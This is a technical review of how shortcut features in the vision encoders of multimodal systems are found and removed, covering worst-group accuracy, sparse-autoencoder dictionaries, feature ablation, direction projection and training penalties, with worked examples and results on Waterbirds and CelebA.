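# Finding and removing shortcut features in the vision encoders of multimodal systems

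## What a shortcut is and how a vision encoder passes it on

A vision encoder is the part of an AI system that turns an image into lists of numbers, which a classifier or a language model uses to name a disease, answer a question or write a caption. A shortcut, or spurious cue, is a property of the image that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence for it, so it fails when conditions change. If an encoder encodes such a cue, the systems built on it can come to depend on the cue too. Researchers have therefore started to look for shortcuts inside the encoder, using sparse autoencoders (small networks that rebuild the encoder's numbers as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary). They hope that a cue will appear as a separate direction, and that switching the direction off will end the dependence.

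### Shortcuts and worst-group accuracy

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example of a shortcut in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance on images where position no longer indicated shape, because it had learned position and ignored shape.

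A shortcut is a decision rule that works on test images drawn from the same distribution as the training images but fails on images that differ systematically from them. An overfitted rule, by contrast, already fails on new images from the training distribution. The usual practice of testing on a randomly held-out part of the dataset therefore catches overfitting but not shortcuts.

The table below uses invented counts to show how a good average can hide the failure. A classifier separates cows from camels in a collection where most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand.

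| Animal (label) | Ground (cue) | Test images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | Grass | 480 | 475 | 99% |
| Cow | Sand | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Camel | Sand | 470 | 465 | 99% |
| Camel | Grass | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| All | | 1,000 | 966 | 96.6% |

The classifier gets 12 of the 20 cows on sand wrong, which costs it little more than one percentage point overall. Worst-group accuracy is the measure that exposes this. It divides the test images into groups, one for each combination of label and cue, computes the accuracy in each group and keeps the lowest value:

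worst-group accuracy = min over groups *g* of (correct images in *g* ÷ all images in *g*)

Here it is 40%. One cue with two values gives four groups, and a second such cue gives eight.

Real networks can have a large gap between average and worst-group accuracy. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. A standard image network reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces where the label was hair colour and the cue was gender, accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group. The same networks had correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in their worst group, so the gap did not show up in training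 accuracy.

If the training data had the proportions in the table, the rare counterexamples, cows on sand and camels on grass, would be the only images that penalised a rule based on the ground. Without them, the rule "grass means cow" fits the labels exactly as well as a rule based on the animal. In this case, called perfect confounding, the cue and the label always occur together, so the labels give a model no basis for choosing between the two rules. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that the standard repairs, which reweight the counterexamples or retrain on them, cannot be used when there are none. A test set with the same gap would not reveal the problem, because it lacks the groups in which the model would fail.

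### Inside a vision transformer

Many current encoders are vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted this design from language models. The network cuts an image of *H* by *W* pixels into square patches of side *P*, which gives *HW/P²* patches. A 224-by-224 image with 16-pixel patches, for example, gives 196. A learned matrix turns each patch's pixel values into a vector of fixed length, and the network adds a second vector that marks the patch's position. The sum is called a token. One extra token, the class or CLS token, belongs to no patch and summarizes the whole image.

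The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, each with two steps. In the attention step, several attention heads work in parallel. For every token, a head computes a set of weights over all the tokens and uses them to form a weighted sum of information from across the image. Each head has its own learned weights and so can move different information. After that, a small two-layer network (an MLP) processes each token on its own. Both steps add their result to what the token already held. Leaving out a normalisation, for a token vector *z*:

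*z′* = *z* + attention(*z*, all other tokens)

*z*<sub>next</sub> = *z′* + MLP(*z′*)

The "Base" version has 12 layers with 12 heads each and uses vectors of 768 numbers. The "Large" version has 24 layers with 16 heads each and uses vectors of 1,024 numbers. An activation is the list of numbers that the network holds at one layer for one token or for the whole image. For a 224-pixel image, the Base version produces 197 lists of 768 numbers after each layer, and a researcher can look for a cue in any of them.

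Attention spans the whole image from the first layer onward. A cue in one corner may enter the network through only three patches, but attention heads can copy information about it into the CLS token and any other patch. An object's location in the image is therefore only a rough guide to where the encoder holds information about it.

### Two kinds of vision-language model

A vision-language model takes both images and text, and a vision encoder can be part of one in two ways. One is to match images with text, as CLIP does. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Its image encoder and text encoder each produce an embedding, a vector in a shared space. For a batch of *N* pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors divided by the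 product of their lengths) of the *N* true pairs and lowers that of the *N² − N* false ones. Each batch held 32,768 pairs.

The trained model can classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a cow." and "A photo of a camel.", and the system picks the class whose text embedding is closest to the image embedding. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, without using its 1.28 million labelled training images.

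They also point out that this procedure is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder, and the arithmetic shows how a shortcut gets in. With all embeddings scaled to length one, the choice between cow and camel depends on the sign of

(*t*<sub>cow</sub> − *t*<sub>camel</sub>) · *i*

where *t* stands for a text embedding and *i* for the image embedding. Anything in the image that moves *i* along the difference between the two texts changes the score. If captions about cows mostly accompany pictures of grass, grass helps to match image and caption during training, and there is every reason to expect it to push *i* towards "cow".

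Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) observe in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* that zero-shot use also leaves no later stage at which to correct this. They tested 194 public CLIP-type models. Models with more parameters tended to do better on ImageNet (rank correlation 0.68), but size had almost no relation to worst-group accuracy (0.05) on UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which both the background and a nearby object correlate with the type of car. Three models with ImageNet scores between 83.0% and 85.0% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%. In comparisons that varied only the size of the encoder, larger encoders lost an average of 4.2 points on UrbanCars, but nearly half the comparisons showed a gain, so the safer reading is that size does not reliably help. The training data had a clearer effect. Models trained on one carefully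 filtered dataset averaged 78.7% in the worst group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size.

The other kind of vision-language model writes text. LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, joins CLIP's image encoder to a language model. The encoder turns an image into a grid of patch activations *Z*, and a learned matrix *W* converts them into vectors *H* = *WZ* of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model processes these visual tokens alongside the words of the user's question. Liu and colleagues first trained only *W*, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained *W* and the language model together on example questions and instructions. They kept the encoder frozen throughout. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, presents this combination of a strong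 frozen encoder, a shallow projector and a capable language model as a minimal template.

The two designs use different outputs of the encoder. CLIP models with a vision transformer compare text with an embedding computed from the final CLS token, whereas LLaVA passes the grid of patch features to its language model. Removing a cue from the final CLS activation could therefore repair a zero-shot classifier without changing a LLaVA-style system.

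### One encoder, many systems

Because training a strong encoder is expensive, developers reuse existing ones, and a new system can inherit a cue that the encoder learned to rely on. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, tested this by adding a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet and training a network on the result. They then froze everything but the network's last layer and retrained that layer on other tasks, using images without squares. Adding a square at test time still caused errors across the new tasks.

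They explain the effect with a linear model. Each training step changes the weights *w* by a multiple of a training image *x*. If a cue corresponds to a direction *u* at right angles to every new training image, no step can change *w* · *u*. Training on new data that never vary the cue therefore leaves the model as sensitive to it as before.

The same team also found the effect with cues that nobody had planted. Ordinary ImageNet networks associate a round yellow shape with the class "tennis ball". After these networks were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small images with ten classes and no tennis balls, pasting such a shape onto the pictures still shifted their answers. The shape did not affect networks trained only on CIFAR-10.

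How hard an inherited cue is to remove depends on what the developer can change. Salman and colleagues spread the yellow square evenly over the classes of the new training data. This did not fully remove the model's sensitivity to the square when the encoder was frozen, but it did when they trained every layer. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, confirmed that fine-tuned models inherit biases, but found that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data correct them, often with negligible loss of performance. That remedy requires someone to know the cue and have images in which it varies. LLaVA's frozen encoder resembles the harder of Salman's two settings, though a trainable language model has much more capacity to discount a cue than a single retrained layer.

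Newer systems that generate text do rely on such cues. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to propose things that often accompany an object and an object detector to rank photographs by how clearly those things appear. It then compared how often models recognized the object in photographs from the two ends of the ranking. On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, the recognition rate of Qwen3.5-9B fell from 96.9% with the cue to 86.4% without it, and that of GPT-4o-mini fell from 88.0% to 67.6%. These are averages over the strongest cue found for each object, so a typical cue will matter less. Naming the cue in the prompt did not eliminate the drop.

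Hosseini and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on a vision encoder's averaged patch activations, without the language model. Recognition dropped by about 6 points on average when the cue was missing, close to the drop for the complete Qwen2-VL model on the same dataset. This shows that the cue is present in the encoder's output, where later components can use it, but not that the language model's errors start in the encoder, because a classifier trained this way can learn a shortcut of its own.

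### Encoded and relied on

A model can encode a cue without relying on it. A cue is encoded if it can be read from the activations. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to detect the cue. The model relies on the cue if changing it changes the output. Testing this requires an intervention, such as putting the same bird on a different background and checking whether the answer changes.

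A linear example shows the difference between encoding a feature and relying on it. Suppose the output is *s* = *w* · *z* + *b*, and changing the background moves the activation *z* along a direction *v*. The activation encodes the background, because measuring *z* along *v* recovers it. The output relies on the background only if *w* · *v* is not zero. For example, if *z* = (shape, background) and *w* = (1, 0), a probe can recover the background perfectly from *z*, but the output depends only on shape.

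Fel and colleagues produced this situation in a full-sized encoder. They trained DINOv2, a vision transformer, on a perfectly confounded version of Waterbirds, and ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. They then penalized the output's dependence on a background direction, estimated from pictures of the same birds on both backgrounds. This raised worst-group accuracy to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the form of the penalty. With three of the forms, the original background direction still detected the background almost perfectly, so the encoder continued to represent land and water even though the classifier had largely stopped using them.

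A failed probe can also mislead, because whether a feature counts as encoded always depends on the probe used. In another run, the team applied LEACE, which removes a concept by equalising average activations, at an intermediate layer. A newly fitted linear probe then detected the background only slightly better than chance (0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect), but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again two layers later.

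In the dictionary approach, finding a feature that responds to a cue is therefore evidence only that the encoder encodes the cue. Testing whether the model relies on the cue requires switching the feature off and measuring the output, ideally in the group that the shortcut harms.

### Why clinical imaging is a good test

The distinction between encoding a feature and using it is a practical problem in medicine. Glocker, Jones and colleagues warn that a model may encode a patient's race or sex and use it for predictions, and add that it remains unclear how to establish whether a model does this (*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, 2023).

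Clinical imaging also has a record of accidental shortcuts documented by other researchers, which most collections of photographs lack. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) reviewed several of these shortcuts in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* and published labels for one. Such labels are valuable because computing worst-group accuracy requires knowing which images contain the cue. The known cues range from visible objects, such as chest drains, rulers, ink and plasters, and written markers to traces of the hospital, scanner or patient that have no fixed location in the image.

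At the far end of that range, people cannot see the cue at all. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a simple probe, fitted to the frozen activations of a chest X-ray model, with three experienced radiologists who judged the sex, age and race of the same patients from the images. The probe predicted these attributes more accurately than the radiologists did. This limits any method that relies on people to interpret what it finds. A person can look at the images that most strongly activate a dictionary feature and recognise a ruler in all of them, but cannot identify the feature this way when the images share nothing that people can see.

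## How dictionary features are learned, chosen and switched off

To remove a shortcut with a dictionary, a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the encoder's activations, picks the features that respond to the cue, and edits the activations so those features stop contributing to the output. A mistake at any step can leave the cue in place or remove useful information along with it.

### Learning the dictionary

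Single neurons, the individual numbers in an activation, would be the simplest units to inspect, but many respond to several unrelated things, and switching off such a neuron would remove more than the cue. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Sparse Steering (VS2)*, attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than a layer has neurons, so different concepts share the same neurons. This is possible because a space with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at exact right angles to each other, but for many thousands at almost right angles. The concepts interfere little as long as few of them appear in any one patch.

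In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features in a blind test. They drew 640 visualizations per layer at random from both kinds and rated how interpretable each one was. Sixteen people from outside the field also rated them. Both groups found the SAE features clearly more interpretable than the neurons at every layer. However, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons in a language model's MLP steps are as sparse a basis as SAE features. They did not study vision encoders, but their result is a good reason to test raw neurons alongside any dictionary.

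An SAE has an encoder and a decoder of its own, separate from the vision encoder under study. In the form that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use, an activation *z* gives

*f* = ReLU(*W*<sub>enc</sub>(*z* − *b*<sub>dec</sub>) + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

*ẑ* = *W*<sub>dec</sub> *f* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, so *f* is a list of strengths, one per feature and none below zero. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the direction *d<sub>j</sub>* of one feature. The reconstruction *ẑ* is therefore a constant plus the sum of all the terms *f<sub>j</sub>d<sub>j</sub>*, and the reconstruction error is *e* = *z* − *ẑ*. Training lowers

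‖*z* − *ẑ*‖² + *λ* Σ *f<sub>j</sub>*

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second, the L1 penalty, rewards using few features at low strength. Stevens and colleagues rescale every direction to length one after each training step. Otherwise training could shrink the strengths and lengthen the directions to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making the description sparser.

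Top-K SAEs have no penalty. They keep the *k* largest values and set the rest to zero:

*f* = TopK(*W*<sub>enc</sub>(*z* − *b*<sub>dec</sub>))

The choice between an L1 penalty and top-K affects how completely a cue can be removed, because the L1 penalty makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths. For a single feature with a true strength of 2, the loss (2 − *f*)² + *λf* is lowest at *f* = 2 − *λ*/2, which is 1.5 when *λ* = 1. Subtracting the feature at its measured strength would then leave a quarter of it behind. Top-K SAEs avoid this shrinkage, but they use the same number of features for a crowded patch as for a blank one.

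Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained both kinds on a CLIP encoder whose activations have 768 numbers. Their dictionaries hold 49,152 features, 64 for every number in the activation; Stevens and colleagues used 24,576. Sparser SAEs reconstruct the activations less accurately. On the output of one MLP step in the middle of the network, an L1 SAE with about 368 active features per token explained 77% of the variance. An L1 SAE trained with a penalty ten times weaker explained 98%, but it needed about 1,840 active features per token, more than twice the number of values in the activation.

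Large dictionaries also tend to contain dead features, which almost never activate. A feature at zero receives no training signal through ReLU or Top-K, so it cannot recover on its own. Joseph and colleagues added a loss term called ghost gradients to counter this.

The researcher must also decide which tokens to train the dictionary on. Joseph and colleagues found 300 to 700 active features on CLIP's patch tokens, with the highest counts near the centre of the image, whereas the CLS token had few until about layer 6 or 7. Stevens and colleagues trained on patch tokens, and Chatzoudis and colleagues on CLS tokens. A patch dictionary shows where in the image a feature is active, which helps people recognise a local object such as a ruler. But a CLIP classifier uses only the final CLS token, so patch tokens have to be edited at an early enough layer for attention to carry the change to the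 CLS token.

### Choosing the features

A trained dictionary is a numbered list of directions without names. If a researcher already has a cue in mind, the most direct way to find its features is to compare images with and without it. Joseph and colleagues split the training images into those two sets and select

*F* = { *j* : (mean of *f<sub>j</sub>* with the cue) > (mean of *f<sub>j</sub>* without the cue) + *τ* }

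They try thresholds *τ* from 0.000001 to 1 at each layer, switch off the selected features and measure accuracy on validation images. A strict version picks the threshold that does best on both overall and worst-group accuracy. A relaxed version prioritises worst-group accuracy and allows a drop of up to 4% in the others. The rule needs a cue label for every training image, and both cue and class labels for the validation images, so it cannot find a cue that nobody has labelled.

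The rule can also select the wrong features when the cue and class are correlated. Suppose 90% of pictures with water and 10% of pictures without water show waterbirds, and a feature has strength 1 on every waterbird and 0 on everything else. Its mean is 0.9 with the cue and 0.1 without it, so the rule selects it as a water feature for any threshold below 0.8, although it responds only to the bird. Tuning on validation accuracy offers some protection, since removing bird features should lower accuracy. Comparing images with and without the cue within each class would remove this difference, but that is impossible when the cue and class always occur together. Fel and colleagues avoided this problem with their paired pictures of 64 birds, in which only the background changes.

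A variant of the rule sorts cases by the number of errors in the model's report. In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) studied language models that write chest X-ray reports. They kept the roughly 500 features whose mean activation differed most between the reports with the most errors and those with the fewest. They then switched off each feature in turn on 100 held-out cases and counted the errors again. This method needs reference reports but no cue labels, and its second step measures each feature's effect on errors instead of relying on a correlation.

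Attribution starts from the model's output and estimates how much each feature contributes to it. For an output score *m*, such as the score of one class, the estimate is

contribution of *j* ≈ (∂*m*/∂*f<sub>j</sub>*) × (*f<sub>j</sub>* − *f<sub>j</sub>*⁰)

where *f<sub>j</sub>*⁰ is a reference value. Kim and colleagues use the median over the dataset and apply the same idea to the links between features in neighbouring layers, so that they can trace a class score back through the network. Gradients in vision transformers are noisy. Correcting them raised the share of the class score that the selected features reproduced from 74.2% to 94.1% in one model.

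Attribution needs no cue labels, and it gives evidence of what the model relies on, whereas a difference in means shows only what the model encodes. For one picture of a freight car, the strongest features were a container, wheels and graffiti, but a person still had to recognise that graffiti does not make something a freight car. Kim and colleagues examined seven ImageNet classes with shortcuts that other researchers had already reported, so they knew roughly what to look for. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) tries to narrow the search further using gradients on the model's errors. On waterbirds that a network had missed, a sea-background concept was systematically added, while the bird concept changed much less. Researchers could use that pattern to find a suspicious concept before anyone has named it.

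Matching features to text needs no image labels, only a list of words. Joseph and colleagues set a feature to a very high strength in all patches and record which of 5,000 words CLIP then favours. Of 12,000 features sampled from layer 11, 1,322 changed the output enough to count as steerable. One feature that did not correspond to a single word made CLIP favour "sand", "desert" and "beach", but also "mouse". Kim and colleagues object that automated naming with CLIP depends on a fixed vocabulary and works poorly for subtle concepts. A cue such as the trace of a particular scanner may have no word in the list, and the captions CLIP was trained on are unlikely to mention it.

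The remaining method is inspection. In the interface that Stevens and colleagues built, a user marks some patches, and the program lists the most active features and shows the images that activate each one most. This requires no labels and can reveal an unexpected cue if a person can see it. Inspection can also mislead. When Stevens and colleagues looked for a DINOv2 feature that responds to pictures of Brazil, they found one, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most were of lamps. Kim and colleagues, who labelled about 6,600 features by hand, had the most difficulty with the middle layers, where features stood for things like the narrow space between two objects. Fel and colleagues automated inspection for chest X-rays by having a language model judge which features were spurious.

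| Way of choosing | What it needs | Can it find a cue nobody has named? |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in mean activation | Images labelled for the cue; class labels too for tuning on worst-group accuracy | No |
| Attribution to the output | An output to explain and images that contain the cue | Yes, if someone then recognises the feature as spurious |
| Matching to text | A word list and a model that links words to images | Only if the list has a suitable word |
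| Inspection | Time, or a language model to judge the images | Yes, if the cue is visible and recognisable |

### Switching a feature off

Stevens and colleagues treat a feature's apparent meaning as a hypothesis and test it by changing the feature's strength. They compute the strengths *f* and the error *e*, change some strengths to get *f′*, decode *f′*, add *e* back and run the rest of the model. In a picture of a blue jay, they suppressed a feature that seemed to stand for blue feathers, and the classifier's answer changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. When they suppressed a sand feature in all patches of a beach scene, a model that labels each part of an image relabelled the sand as "earth, ground" or "water" and left the other regions largely unchanged. These are selected examples, so they show that one feature can control an answer but not how often it does.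 A feature can also be broader than its name, since suppressing a "car" feature removed a van as well.

Their procedure reduces to a short formula. The edited activation is *z′* = *e* + *W*<sub>dec</sub>*f′* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>, and since *e* = *z* − *ẑ*, this equals

*z′* = *z* + *W*<sub>dec</sub>(*f′* − *f*)

Setting feature *j* to zero changes the model's activation only by subtracting that feature's contribution, which gives *z′* = *z* − *f<sub>j</sub>d<sub>j</sub>*. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) defines ablation in the same way, as subtracting a feature's exact contribution from every token of a layer.

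The alternative is to replace the activation with the edited reconstruction, *z′* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*f′* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>, which discards *e*. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the final CLS token with its unedited reconstruction, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 20.3 percentage points across three datasets and two CLIP encoders. Anyone who edits a feature this way may therefore mistake damage from the reconstruction for the effect of the edit. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, working inside a language model, found that results got much worse once the reconstruction made up a quarter or more of the activation, and chose to add only the difference.

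Keeping *e* also keeps any part of the cue that the dictionary failed to capture, so a researcher should check how much of the activation the dictionary explains on the images in question. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained one SAE on three datasets together and used it to amplify features. On a bird dataset, its unexplained variance was 1.93 (always predicting the average activation would score 1), and accuracy fell from 51.8% to 48.8%. An SAE trained only on the bird images raised accuracy to 52.7%. The researchers suggest leaving an image unedited when its reconstruction error is too high. This makes sense when the goal is higher accuracy, but in shortcut removal it would leave the shortcut in place on the images the dictionary describes worst.

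### Projecting out a direction

Projection needs no dictionary. Given a concept direction *v* of length one, it removes everything that the activation contains along *v*:

*z′* = *z* − (*z* · *v*)*v*

A small example shows how this differs from switching off a feature. Suppose that disease has the direction (1, 0) and a chest drain the direction (0.6, 0.8), and that an image contains 1 unit of disease and 2 units of drain. Its activation is

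1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6)

A classifier that reads along (1, 0) gives a score of 2.2, of which 1.0 comes from the disease and 1.2 from the drain. A perfect dictionary would list the drain feature at strength 2. The two edits then give

zeroing the drain feature: (2.2, 1.6) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.0, 0), score 1.0

projecting out the drain direction: (2.2, 1.6) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48), score 0.64

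Projection subtracts 2.6 units because it removes everything that lies along the drain direction. Two of those units come from the drain and 0.6 from the disease, whose direction is not at right angles to the drain's. Subtracting the extra 0.6 lowers the disease score by a further 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. In general, if *c* is the cosine between the two directions, projection leaves a fraction 1 − *c*² of the disease score, however much drain there is. The score of an image with 1 unit of disease and no drain also falls from 1.0 to 0.64, whereas zeroing a feature that is already at zero changes nothing. A lower decision threshold could compensate in this example, but in a real encoder the disease signal would shrink while unrelated variation largely kept its size.

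The dictionary's advantage depends on learning the two directions separately and measuring their strengths correctly. If an L1 penalty had reduced the drain's measured strength to 1.5, zeroing the drain feature would leave a score of 1.3. If disease and drain always appeared together in this ratio during training, the dictionary would tend to merge them, because the penalty is lower for one feature of strength 2.72 than for two with a total strength of 3. Switching off the merged feature would remove the disease's contribution as well as the drain's and take the score to zero.

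Projection can fail when *v* is a probe's direction, the obvious choice, because the direction that best detects a cue may not be the direction in which the cue moves the activation. In the example, the disease does not affect the second number, so a probe can recover the exact amount of drain from that number alone, and its direction is (0, 1). Projecting out this direction turns (2.2, 1.6) into (2.2, 0), which leaves the score at 2.2 with the drain's contribution intact.

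*From Hope to Safety* (2023) makes this point about concept directions taken from classifier weights and recommends a direction based on covariance:

*h* = Σ (*a* − *ā*)(*t* − *t̄*)

where *a* is an image's activation, *t* is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if not, and bars mark averages. With such yes-or-no labels, the sum works out to a positive multiple of the mean activation with the cue minus the mean without it. If disease and drain are independent in the labelled images, that difference points along (0.6, 0.8), as it should. If they are correlated, it tilts towards the disease, the same flaw that affects choosing features by their means. Fel and colleagues also found that a difference of means worked better on Waterbirds than the probes they tried.

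### Penalising dependence during training

A developer who can retrain the model does not have to edit activations at all. The penalty that Fel and colleagues used on Waterbirds is an extra term in the training loss:

total loss = task loss + *λ* × average of *ν*²

In the simplest version, *ν* = ∇*s*(*z*) · *v*, which is the rate at which the output *s* changes as the activation *z* moves along *v*. Another version measures how much the output changes when the activation's component along *v* is replaced with the component from a different image.

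In the drain example, *ν* is (1, 0) · (0.6, 0.8) = 0.6 for every image. A new readout along (1, −0.75) would reduce *ν* to zero and give a score of 2.2 − 0.75 × 1.6 = 1.0, which is the full disease signal without the drain's contribution. No dictionary would be needed. The penalty does not guarantee this outcome, because a finite *λ* only discourages dependence and the task loss must preserve the disease signal.

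If the encoder is also trained, the penalty can fail. When Fel and colleagues held *v* fixed, the output stopped depending on the original background direction, but the encoder came to represent the background along a different one. They therefore recomputed *v* from the paired images every 100 steps in their main experiments. In a separate comparison, recomputing it every 50 steps tracked the change, and worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to 95%. Some versions of the penalty multiply the gradient by *z* · *v*, the amount of the cue in the activation. Training can reduce these penalties by erasing the cue from the activation without changing the readout.

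### Controls

Any disturbance that shifts the classifier's decisions could improve results for the worst group. A first check is to switch off the same number of randomly chosen features, as Joseph and colleagues did. This control can easily be too weak, because if about 500 of 49,152 features are active on a token, a random feature has only about a 1% chance of affecting it. The random features should therefore match the chosen ones in how often and how strongly they activate. Li compares ablations only for features that are active on at least eight images in each of two sets and have a measurable effect on the output, and a similar filter would work here. Li also trained SAEs whose directions stayed random. None of their features reproduced the effect of ablating a feature from a fully trained SAE, which suggests that the learned directions matter.

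The second comparison applies the same selection rule to raw neurons to test whether the dictionary adds anything to the units the network already has. Kim and colleagues found that selected features reproduced 94.1% of a class score, while selected neurons reproduced 61.4%. Joseph and colleagues also included neurons, but apparently used individual values from the activations passed between layers. Arora and colleagues found sparse neurons inside the MLP steps, so a stricter control would include those neurons.

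A simple direction, such as a difference of means, is a stronger baseline. It needs the same cue labels as the selection rule of Joseph and colleagues, but no dictionary. If projecting it out works equally well, the dictionary's remaining advantage is that it may reveal cues nobody has labelled. Chatzoudis and colleagues made a related comparison, though they aimed to raise accuracy, not to remove a cue. Steering with selected SAE features beat a plain difference of mean embeddings in four of six tests, by 0.1 to 4.9 points, and did worse in the other two.

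Finally, the edit should preserve accuracy on images that the shortcut does not affect. After Kim and colleagues switched off features such as graffiti, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 0.849 to 0.848. The model's score for distinguishing images of the real object from images that showed only the cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1.0 is perfect.

Gains like this are easier to judge against what was achievable. One benchmark for language-model SAEs, which *Aligned Training* (2026) describes, trains a classifier on data where profession and gender are correlated, switches off the gender features and tests on balanced data. *AbsTopK* (2025) expresses the result as a share of the possible improvement:

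(accuracy after the edit − accuracy before) ÷ (best achievable accuracy − accuracy before)

Kim and colleagues give an upper bound of 0.917, from a method that analyses all the training images of each class. Their edit raised the score from 0.854 to 0.904, which by the same arithmetic is 79% of the possible gain (0.050 ÷ 0.063).

In medicine, average accuracy on unaffected images is too coarse a check, because a cue can be a shortcut and still carry clinical meaning. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that forcing a model to ignore a factor can remove a shortcut, suppress a real difference in how disease appears, or both. It recommends changing the suspected cue while preserving the clinical content, and examining every combination of disease and cue. For chest drains, a successful edit should raise the model's scores for collapsed lungs without a drain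 relative to healthy lungs with one. The model should still separate collapsed from healthy lungs among patients with drains.

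## Bird backgrounds and hair colour: the controlled tests

Sagawa and colleagues used Waterbirds and CelebA to show how far worst-group accuracy can fall below the average, and other researchers now test repairs on the same datasets. Every image has labels for both the class and the cue, so accuracy in each of the four groups is easy to compute. People can also see and name the cues. If dictionary features cannot remove a shortcut here, they are unlikely to do better with a cue that nobody can see.

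### The datasets

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset in which the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Each image combines a bird from CUB, a collection of bird photographs, with a scene from Places, a collection of photographed locations. Because the bird and the scene come from different photographs, a researcher can show the same bird on water and on land and measure the effect of the background alone. The background fills much of the picture, so many patches carry information about it.

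CelebA consists of real photographs of celebrities, annotated for attributes such as gender, blond hair and eyeglasses. Researchers can choose which attribute is the label and which is the cue, so two results on CelebA may concern different shortcuts. Joseph and colleagues tested CLIP with gender as the label and blond hair as the cue. Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, used hair colour as the label and gender as the cue, as Sagawa and colleagues had done. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, also used hair colour as the label, but their cue was eyeglasses.

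### Switching off features inside CLIP

Joseph and colleagues tested CLIP ViT-B/32, a Base-size encoder with 32-pixel patches, as a zero-shot classifier. They trained dictionaries on the activations passed from one layer to the next, some with ImageNet images and others with CelebA or Waterbirds images. They switched off the features that their difference-in-means rule selected under the strict or the relaxed criterion, in each layer separately, and measured accuracy on test images.

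| Task and criterion | Worst group before | Worst group after | Best layer | Overall accuracy | Net errors corrected in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, strict | 77.78% | 81.11% | 7 and 8 | 92.78% → 93.3–93.6% | 6 of 40 |
| CelebA, relaxed | 77.78% | 86.67% | 9 | 92.78% → 94.72% | 16 of 40 |
| Waterbirds, strict | 22.43% | 24.61% | 2 | 68.81% → 68.99% | 14 of 498 |
| Waterbirds, relaxed | 22.43% | 36.60% | 5 | 68.81% → 70.07% | 91 of 498 |

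The last column is calculated from the percentages, which are consistent with worst groups of 180 faces and 642 birds. Under the strict criterion, the edit led to a net gain of six correctly classified faces and 14 correctly classified birds. The main results list a worst-group accuracy of 24.61% on Waterbirds alongside an overall accuracy of 71.95%, but the full results show that the two figures come from different dictionaries. The dictionary with the higher overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.65%.

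These results are also the best of many attempts. On CelebA, Joseph and colleagues report 58 combinations of layer and dictionary, and picking the highest of 58 test scores somewhat overstates the method's benefit. The gain is probably not pure luck, because three different dictionaries reached 81.11% at layers 7 and 8, and at every layer at least one dictionary beat the unedited model. The strict result on Waterbirds is much weaker. Of 36 combinations, five raised worst-group accuracy, two lowered it and 29 left it unchanged. The dictionary trained on the Waterbirds images never changed it.

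The relaxed criterion allows a loss of up to 4% in the other groups, yet overall accuracy rose more than under the strict one. The strict criterion therefore seems to have been too cautious, since the thresholds it ruled out on the validation images would have improved both measures on the test images.

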